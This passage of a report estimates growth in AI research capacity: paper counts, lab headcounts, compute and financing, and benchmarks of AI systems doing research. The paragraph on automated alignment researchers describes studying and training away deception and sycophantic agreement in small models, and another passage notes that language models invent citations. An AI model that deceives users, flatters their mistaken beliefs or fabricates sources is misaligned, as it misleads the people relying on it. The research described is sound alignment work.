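| NeurIPS attendance | 2010–2025 | 22% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2017–2025 | 27% |
| ICML submissions | 2015–2025 | 28% |
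| NeurIPS attendance | 2014–2019 | 38% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2017–2020 | 43% |
| AAAI submissions | 2025–2026 | 77% to over 130% |
| ICML submissions | 2025–2026 | 104% |

Growth rates measured over five years or more are more trustworthy, provided they don't start or end in a virtual year, and they mostly fall between about 18 and 38 percent. The jumps of 2026 followed several years of slower growth at NeurIPS and came just as AI made papers much easier to write, so they may not reflect faster-than-exponential growth.

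### arXiv's figures

The same jump appears at arXiv, a free online archive where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10 percent a year for the first eight years, then 40 percent a year for the next two.

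Submissions grew fastest in AI, but reports differ on whether the sixfold rise was in all of computer science or only in AI. The journalist Gault (2026) wrote that computer science submissions had grown sixfold in two years, while Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new rules, attributed that rise to the narrower AI category alone. Avasthi's account is more plausible. Submissions across all fields rose by about 19,800, so if computer science had grown sixfold and no other field had shrunk, it could have made up at most a fifth of arXiv submissions in 2024. Its actual share was already much larger.

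On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, compared with the increase of about 3 percent that recent growth would have produced. One month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit, but there is no sign of a large immediate effect.

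### Why submissions are not researchers

The number of submissions is the product of three quantities:

submissions = researchers × papers per researcher × submissions per paper

If papers per researcher and submissions per paper stayed constant, submissions would grow at the same rate as researchers, even if each person wrote several papers. But both can change. Suppose that in one year the number of researchers grows 20 percent, papers per researcher 30 percent and submissions per paper 10 percent. Submissions then grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 72 percent, which is more than three times the growth in researchers.

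The number of submissions per paper depends on what authors do after a rejection. Conferences reject about three-quarters of papers, and many authors send the same work to the next conference, where it counts again. A forum post, *ICLR 2026*, predicted a "mass migration" of rejected papers because ICLR's reviews were due two days before the submission deadline of CVPR, the main computer vision conference. If authors resubmit 60 percent of rejected papers each time, the average paper is submitted 1.8 times. If they resubmit 80 percent, the average is 2.5, so submissions rise by more than a third with no new papers or researchers. Resubmission also means that adding up the totals for several conferences counts many papers more than once.

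Resubmission can lead to more resubmission. In explaining why it now asks authors to rank their own papers, ICML said that unreliable review scores encourage people to submit more borderline work in the hope of a lucky result. More submissions require more reviewers, many of them inexperienced, which makes the scores even less reliable.

The number of papers per researcher has also been rising. Boboris described a sharp increase in submissions per author across open-access archives. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, complained of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. ICLR said in its 2027 submission policies that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors were each listed on more than 20 submissions to the 2026 conference, and that none of them had more than 20 accepted. It blamed competition for jobs,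 which pushes both newcomers and established researchers to publish more. According to the news article *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, a recent study found that many conference submissions had earlier been on sale from paper mills, businesses that produce papers for paying authors.

Larger teams have the opposite effect. If papers go from five authors to six and each person still appears on two papers a year, the same number of papers represents 20 percent more people, so a paper count understates growth in the workforce. But people in larger teams often appear on more papers, which can cancel the effect.

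Even an accurate count of authors would not measure how much work goes into improving AI. NeurIPS says that people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology have joined its community. A physicist who uses a neural network to analyse telescope data and submits the result to NeurIPS instead of a physics journal adds to the count, but may do nothing to make AI more capable. Similarly, once language models became popular, a linguist could present much the same research as machine learning.

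The conferences have grown and added ways to take part. NeurIPS had three tracks for papers in 2025 and five core tracks in 2026, so a total across all tracks would rise faster than the main-track figure. NeurIPS (2026) also accepted 102 workshops, which are smaller meetings with their own calls for papers, up from 63 the year before. Agarwal and colleagues told ICML authors that they no longer had to attend for their papers to appear in the proceedings, so authors can submit without having to pay for a trip to Seoul.

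### Papers written with AI

AI has made papers easier to produce, but these totals don't show how many of the new papers exist because of it. Submissions were growing rapidly well before capable AI writing tools existed. NeurIPS submissions grew fastest from 2017 to 2020, and ICLR notes that much of the field's growth predates AI systems able to play a substantive part in research. The recent jump is better evidence of an AI effect. arXiv's growth rate quadrupled within two years, and submissions to ICML and AAAI each roughly doubled in one. The research workforce can't easily double in a year because a doctorate takes several, although people can move in from other fields more quickly.

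Fake references offer some direct evidence of unchecked AI use, because language models often invent plausible citations. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others, which found nearly 150,000 references to nonexistent papers in work posted to preprint archives in 2025. ChatAI reported that Columbia University researchers analysed 2.5 million medical papers and found fabricated citations in one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

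The share of papers with fake references rose tenfold in under three years, but only to 0.4 percent. It is a poor guide to how many authors use AI, because careful authors remove fake references and some AI-written papers never had any. It is an even poorer guide to how many papers would not exist without AI, since an author who drafts a paper with AI might have written it anyway.

ICLR's checks were more thorough than a simple search for bad citations, but they had the same limit. Software compared the references in every submission with bibliographic databases and the web, and often raised false alarms, for instance over translated titles. At least three people then checked each flagged paper, and the organisers rejected those with confirmed fake references. These rejections partly explain why ICLR rejected more submissions than usual before peer review, but it gave no separate number for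 fake references.

Some of the extra papers may report extra research. Gault notes that scientists use AI to analyse data, write code and design parts of experiments. Avasthi argues that someone with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. If that is right, part of the rise in papers per researcher is a real gain in productivity. Treating that gain as growth in the number of researchers would still be a mistake, and adding it to a separate estimate of research done by AI would count the same work twice.

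Evidence from ICLR suggests that the additional papers are weaker on average. About 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. Those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, though ICLR said that many papers without a qualified author were excellent. Organisers of several conferences say that much of the recent growth comes from such papers.

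Conferences tend to accept a similar share of submissions however many they receive, so counting only accepted papers may not remove the weak ones. ICML accepted 3,260 of 12,107 papers in 2025 and 6,552 of 24,661 in 2026, which is 27 percent both times, so accepted papers doubled along with submissions. The quality of submissions may have held up while their number doubled. More probably, reviewers judge papers partly against each other, in which case much of the inflation in submission counts also affects counts of accepted papers.

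### How submission limits break the series

Before 2026, a rise in submissions reflected how much people wanted to publish. Under arXiv's limit, it also reflects the rule itself and how well people get round it. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper. In a post, theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that rejected papers count towards it, but papers submitted by a co-author do not. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A group with six papers and three willing members can still post all six in a month, but someone working alone would need three months.

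The monthly totals were not comparable even before the limit. In the preceding year, arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, began requiring new authors to find an existing author to endorse them, and introduced one-year bans for AI-generated "slop". Each of these changes should lower the count, so the number of papers people wanted to post probably grew even faster than 40 percent a year.

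ICLR has introduced two limits for 2027. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers, and authors who have never published at a major AI conference may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. ICLR's 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of the second limit's effect. About 20 percent of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40 percent of those came from people who submitted several such papers. That is about 8 percent of all submissions, or about 1,560 papers. If each of these people had submitted only one such paper, the total would have been roughly 4 to 8 percent lower with no change in the number of researchers. Authors can avoid the limit by adding a qualified colleague's name, and ICLR has said it worries that experienced researchers will sell or give away authorship.

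Growth from 2026 to 2027 will therefore be hard to compare with growth in earlier years. A fall at ICLR would not show that the field is shrinking, and a rise at another conference might consist of papers that ICLR turned away.

### What paper counts can still establish

Submission counts are a good measure of reviewers' workload. They also show that machine learning has grown enormously. ICML received almost 12 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2015, and changes in resubmission or writing habits can't plausibly explain all of that increase. Despite their faults, the counts can also be used to show that compute is growing faster than the workforce, because most of the biases described here exaggerate the workforce's growth. ICML submissions grew by an average of 28 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, and training compute now grows by about that much in two months.

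Organisers' remarks about reviewers suggest that the number of skilled people is growing more slowly than the number of papers. ICML says that submissions have grown exponentially while the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly. NeurIPS had to recruit more of its senior reviewers from people who nominated themselves, many of them new to the role. Neither conference gives a growth rate for qualified reviewers, which would be more useful to a forecaster than another count of papers.

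The most practical improvement would be to count distinct authors. Jenkins and Taylor report around 70,000 distinct authors for AAAI-26, or 2.7 for every paper submitted. Someone who submits ten papers counts once, as does someone who resubmits the same paper all year if the count combines all the main conferences. Comparable counts for earlier years would make it possible to separate growth in people from growth in papers per person. ICLR would be a good place to start, because after review it publishes all its submissions, including rejected papers, with their authors' names.

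Names alone are not enough to identify people. The most prolific "author" on Paper Copilot's page for AAAI 2025 is Wei Wang, with 22 papers, followed by Wei Chen and Yang Liu with 17 each. These are very common Chinese names, so each entry probably combines several people. Organisers could avoid most of this problem by publishing yearly totals based on conference accounts.

A count of distinct authors would still include people who barely worked on the papers that list them, and students who wrote one paper and left the field. A separate count of authors who had also published in an earlier year would exclude most of those students. None of these adjustments can capture research that companies keep secret, so forecasters need direct headcounts for that research.

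## Counts of AI researchers, and research done by AI systems

There could be a few thousand AI researchers or several hundred thousand, depending on the definition. The broadest definition includes everyone who publishes on AI, even a doctor who once co-wrote a paper on reading scans. Another includes everyone with a job in AI, many of whom do no research, such as salespeople and lawyers. The people who improve the leading models probably number several thousand, and they matter most for forecasts of AGI.

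AAAI-26 had about 70,000 distinct authors, which is a minimum for the number of AI researchers who publish, since many submitted only to other conferences that year. The number of publishing researchers probably grows more slowly than the 18 to 38 percent a year that most long-run conference figures show.

Total employment in AI is even harder to measure. Official job statistics mostly count AI engineers under broader occupations such as software developer, and any total depends on whether it includes people who, for example, install chatbots at banks. This group matters least for timelines because most of its members deploy existing AI across the economy rather than improve the best models.

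### Staff at the leading companies

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. Anthropic and DeepMind each grew more than threefold over the same period. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarised in Fortune.

| Date | OpenAI staff | Yearly growth since the previous row |
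|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 | |
| March 2025 | about 3,000 | roughly 75–105%, depending on the month in 2021 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | 50% |
| December 2026 (plan) | about 8,000 | equivalent to about 110% |

The last row is a target that two unnamed people described to the newspaper, so the 50 percent growth up to March 2026 is firmer evidence than the apparent acceleration afterward.

These totals do not show how many people do research. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* says most of the new hires will go into product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI is also recruiting specialists to help other companies use its tools. A company that sells to a billion users needs many employees that a laboratory of 300 does not, so the share of staff doing research has probably fallen.

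If the share of staff doing research falls, the number of researchers grows more slowly than total staff. Suppose half of OpenAI's staff did research in 2021 and a quarter did in March 2026. The number of researchers would have risen from 150 to 1,125, a factor of 7.5, while total staff rose by a factor of 15. If four other leading developers each had a research team of that size, about 5,600 people would be working on the leading models. These shares are guesses, but they show how one could arrive at a figure of several thousand.

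Growth at one company also includes people who were already in the field. When OpenAI hires a researcher from Google DeepMind, its headcount rises, but the number of people advancing the leading models stays the same. Hiring an AI professor adds to that number, but not to the number of AI researchers in the world. So the workforce behind the leading models can grow faster than the whole field for a while by hiring from the rest of the field.

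80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to define the workforce that advances AI's capabilities, as opposed to selling products or doing other machine-learning research. It considers what would happen if this workforce had to double every one to three years to keep progress steady. That means growth of 26 to 100 percent a year, a range that includes OpenAI's recent growth and the growth in most of the paper counts. Even the top of the range, 2× a year, is well below the 5× yearly growth in frontier training compute.

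### Researcher-years since 1956

Some arguments about timelines depend on how many researcher-years people have already spent on AI. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2025) estimated this total at 150,000 to 5.4 million, with a mean of 1.7 million. The figures come from an entry in a contest for Fermi estimates, which combine rough guesses for each component of an unknown quantity.

The published code starts with 10 to 12 people, the assumed attendance at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which is usually treated as the founding event of AI. It multiplies that number by four or five to allow for others in the field, which gives 40 to 60 researchers. The number of researchers then grows by 8 to 15 percent a year in ordinary times, changes by −5 to +10 percent a year during two "AI winters" when funding fell sharply, and grows by 15 to 40 percent a year from 2012. The total is the sum of the number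 of researchers in each year.

With the middle value of every range, the code gives about 7,500 researchers in 2012, 166,000 in 2025 and 0.9 million researcher-years altogether. The mean is higher because fast growth adds far more to the total than slow growth takes away. (The code also leaves the second AI winter out of its figures for 1994 to 2011, so the headcount drops by a third in 2012, but this changes the total by only about 5 percent.)

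Most of the uncertainty comes from compounding. The field had about 1,900 researchers by 2012 if ordinary growth before then was 8 percent a year, and about 30,000 if it was 15 percent. The model includes no headcount from a later year that could rule out either figure. A reliable count for 2012 or 2025 would narrow the range much more than a better count of the people at Dartmouth.

The definition of a researcher can change the answer even more. If a workforce has multiplied by the same factor *g* every year for a long time and now has *N* members, then:

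total researcher-years = *N* × *g* / (*g* − 1)

The table applies this formula to three definitions, with invented but plausible inputs.

| Who counts | Researchers now | Yearly growth | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who publishes on AI | 300,000 | 25% | 1.5 million |
| The same people, counting only the third of their time spent on AI | 100,000 full-time equivalents | 25% | 500,000 |
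| Staff who improve the leading models | 5,000 | 60% | about 13,000 |

The first total is more than 100 times the last. The number of people accounts for a factor of 60. Most of the rest comes from the growth rate, because a faster-growing workforce has done less past work per current worker. Niplav's mean is close to the first total, so it fits a broad definition. A far smaller total fits the work that has gone into large language models in particular.

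### Whether AI labour adds to human labour

All these counts leave out research by AI systems, which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* will soon dominate. By their figures, human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster. They expect this to remain true at least until AI surpasses people at all cognitive work. Once total AI labour rivals the human total, combined research effort would grow far faster than it does today, and technology would therefore advance faster.

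The figure of 500 is a ratio of percentage growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine growth in training compute, inference compute (used to run finished models) and algorithmic efficiency, and get a factor of about 25 a year. That is growth of 2,400 percent, compared with about 4 percent for human researchers, and 2,400 / 4 is 600.

The same data look less dramatic when expressed as doubling times. AI labour on this measure doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort about every 18 years, so AI labour doubles about 80 times as often. The human figure covers every field of science, not just AI. If the number of AI researchers grows by 25 percent a year, AI labour doubles only about 14 times as often as that number does.

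At 25× growth a year, AI labour would still overtake human labour within a few years from almost any starting point. This would take 2.2 years if AI labour were a thousandth of human labour today, and 4.3 years if it were a millionth. The argument therefore depends much less on how much research AI does now than on whether 25 times as much effective compute amounts to 25 times as much labour.

Critics fairly object that the figure of 500 includes improvements in AI hardware and methods but counts only the number of human researchers, who also get faster computers and better software every year, and now AI assistants. However, the correction would have to be enormous to close the gap. A company can also turn new chips into more AI workers within days, while a new scientist takes decades to raise and train.

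The growth factors also depend on each other. If researchers stopped finding better algorithms, investors would have less reason to pay for larger training runs, so all the factors could slow at once.

A more basic objection is that AI may be able to do only part of a researcher's work. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

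Replying to criticism of the paper, one of the pair gave a similar example. If AI makes the tasks that fill a fifth of a researcher's time 1,000 times faster, the researcher becomes at most 25 percent faster unless AI can also take over the other tasks.

The same formula implies that the faster programming companies report speeds up a researcher's whole job by much less. In surveys that 80,000 Hours cites, Anthropic's employees put the speed-up in their coding at 1.25× and, seven months later, at 4×. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates about 2× for programmers at AI companies in general, and says the speed-up would reach 20× in 2028 if the trend in the surveys continued. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a 4× speed-up in coding makes the whole job 1.6 times as fast, and a 20× speed-up makes it 1.9 times as fast. Researchers could gain somewhat more by switching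 to projects that need a lot of code.

If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher could get at most 2 times as much done. The limit would be 10 times if AI did 90 percent of the work and 100 times if it did 99 percent. Whether AI labour can be added to human labour therefore depends on the tasks that AI still does badly. AI could contribute modestly for years and then quite suddenly become a near-complete substitute for human labour. A feedback loop of AI improving AI would require that level of substitution.

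### Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Choosing good experiments is one of the tasks that could hold AI back. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same computing time and coding agent, and their best attempt became the standard for that problem.

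The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Until December 2025 the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled every 3.0 months.

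The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason is that progress within a run slows as the easy improvements run out. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, and so needed much less compute to match it. The 3.0-month doubling time describes how quickly AI is reducing the compute its experiments need, and is a poor guide to how quickly its discoveries are improving.

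Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Neither these nor the experts' submissions contained a component new to the research literature, so the lack of invention may reflect the kind of problem or the short budget more than a weakness specific to AI. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

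Every problem came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The human standard still came from experts who could see their scores, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions. A multiplier of 2.3 means that the model needed less than half the computing time to match the best expert on problems someone else had chosen, not that one model equals 2.3 researchers.

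AI models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human and 50 percent for guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals as part of the test, so it measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right.

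AI agents can do a whole cycle of research themselves when a benchmark already defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of fixing ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception and a tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

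For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours developing methods, and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic says that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

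The conditions favoured the agents, which could learn from each result, whereas the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

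Another of their experiments avoids much of this unfairness. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so a human suggestion at the start added little on problems with a clear score. People still chose the faults, picked the benchmarks and set the rules against cheating, and the experiment did not test whether agents could do those jobs.

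In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had nine agents look for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. This took 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models. At 2,000 working hours a year, 800 hours is 0.4 of a researcher-year. But an agent can read and write much faster than a person and may waste hours on ideas an expert would reject at once, so adding agent-hours to human researcher-years would give a fairly meaningless total.

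Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work and judged them by the standards it expects of those employees. In the October 2026 round, six models were given 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 percent and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

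Even so, none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. Epoch's work is mostly analysis and writing about AI, so the test is only indirect evidence about the work of people who build new models. But its results fit those of the other experiments, in which AI does best when someone else has set the problem and a score shows whether an attempt worked.

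A score of 82 percent does not mean that Fable 5.2 could replace 82 percent of Epoch's staff, because someone still has to find and fix the faulty parts of each piece of work. If that takes as long as doing the task from scratch, the model saves no time. At this level, a forecaster should treat AI as raising existing researchers' output, by an amount that varies with the task, and should not also add it to the headcount.

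## How long compute and staff can keep growing

As long as AI assists researchers without replacing them, developers must keep adding chips and people to maintain the current pace of progress. The most detailed argument that they can is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch examined investment, data, chips and electricity, and found no compelling reason for any of them to end the growth in training compute before 2030. A year later, 80,000 Hours thought there was a good chance that compute growth would start to slow after 2028.

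On Epoch's trend, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, some 200 times as much as Grok 4, the largest known run. Training compute would have to grow only about 3.2× a year from Grok 4 to reach that level by January 2030, so the forecast could come true even if growth never returned to 5× a year.

### Growth by taking a larger share

Compute for AI has outgrown the industries that supply it because AI has taken a rising share of their output. Suppose a buyer takes a share *s* of some supply, its purchases multiply by *g* each year, and the supply multiplies by *G*. After *t* years its share is *s* × (*g*/*G*)^*t*, and it takes the whole supply after:

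years left = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*/*G*)

From then on, purchases can grow only as fast as the supply. The buyer's past purchases alone don't show when this will happen, because *g* can stay constant until the buyer's share of the supply can't rise any further.

AI chips take a share of advanced chip production, and the leading developers take a share of AI chips. In the simple case described earlier, the two leading developers use up most of their room to grow faster than the industry within five years. Epoch AI adds that this room would run out sooner if four or five developers were growing that fast.

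Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way. If training compute grows 5× a year, installed compute grows 2.6× a year and runs don't get longer, the largest run would need 10 percent of the world's AI compute by late 2027 and all of it by spring 2031. OpenAI had roughly 10 percent for all purposes at the end of 2025, so a developer that tried to stay on the 5× trend would run short of its own chips years before the largest run needed all the world's AI compute.

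### Length of training runs

Developers can delay that shortage by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, based on 38 models. Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, and a team that starts later with better ones can overtake a team that started earlier.

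A training run that must finish on a given date and lasts *D* years gets compute in proportion to *D*, but its hardware and methods are *D* years old when it ends. If these improve at a continuous rate *r*, effective compute is proportional to *D* × e^(−*rD*), which is greatest when *D* = 1/*r*. Epoch assumed that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×. That gives *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, runs reach this length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

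Faster progress makes the best run shorter. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the same formula would give less than six months.

Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs had settled at about two months, whereas the trend implies runs of nearly five months in September 2025. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster or spread each run over more data centres.

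### Money

Spending on AI infrastructure is still rising quickly. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier. (Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.) The four companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. The research firm TrendForce expects these four, Oracle and four Chinese companies together to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

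In other forecasts, spending levels off soon afterwards. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If a dollar buys 30 to 49 percent more computing power each year, flat spending would cut growth in the computing power of chips sold from 2.5× a year to between 1.3× and 1.5×. But analysts have recently been much too cautious. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

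The cloud companies are running out of cash flow to pay for this growth. Epoch AI found that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23 percent. On those trends, the group's capex would overtake its cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point when Epoch did the analysis in June, and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

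A company that passes that point can keep investing by spending savings, borrowing or selling shares. All five are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. The Decoder reports that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. But capex now depends more on outside investors' confidence than it did when the companies could pay for everything themselves.

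AI developers depend on that confidence even more. Anthropic had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the programme, of which $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips. A specially created company borrows this $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on most of that $30 billion and 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not cover and which is repaid last.

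Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Broadcom and the lenders hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost roughly $700 billion. But if demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to cover developers' debts just as its chip sales were falling.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck. It puts the cost at nearly $7 trillion, citing an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030. Vanguard's consensus figures for 2027 to 2030 total only $4.6 trillion. But The Information based its account on a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, smaller cloud companies with no search or online retail business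 to fund their data centres.

OpenAI shows the most strain. Its revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). In early October its annualised revenue was $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below the company's target (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. A source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years at this year's rate, but far less if OpenAI kept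 tripling its spending on compute.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole. Forlini links the slowdown partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2 and describes customers moving to rivals. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and in early December they traded 45 percent above their initial price. Still, the news about OpenAI helped push down the shares of companies that supply computing power, which suggests that trouble at one large developer could make it more expensive for the others to raise money.

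Even confident investors may be unable to pay for 4× annual growth in compute for long. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can quadruple theirs only if the world's total quadruples. If each dollar buys 49 percent more compute every year, spending must grow 2.7× a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1 percent of world output, and thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

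The cost of a single run is more disputed. *AI in 2030* estimates that the hardware for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion. 80,000 Hours says a run about twice that size would require trillions of dollars. The difference in size is too small to explain the gap between these figures.

### The compute shortage of 2026

While investors worried about revenue, developers had more customers than they could serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying users ran into usage limits and outages. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know the demand, so they risk losing money if they buy too much and losing customers if they buy too little. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged to four million developers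 a week.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's chips could produce. It assumed that Kimi K2.6, a large open model, ran on all 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 percent of all AI computing power. For each stage of the work, Epoch calculated how long the chips would need for the arithmetic and how long they would need to move data in and out of memory, and used the longer time. It then corrected the results using 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model.

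The number of tokens the chips could produce depends heavily on the length of the input. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is common when AI agents work on large programs.

Epoch AI estimated that demand was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and growing about 10× a year, while supply was growing 3.4×. At those rates, demand would overtake the supply for short requests in about 18 months if it started at 4 billion, and in over four years if it started at 200 million. For the longest requests, the high estimate of demand already exceeds supply. These comparisons are rough, since nobody knows how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models, and falling prices have increased use. Supply has also grown faster than Epoch expected. In November, Epoch reported that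 capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

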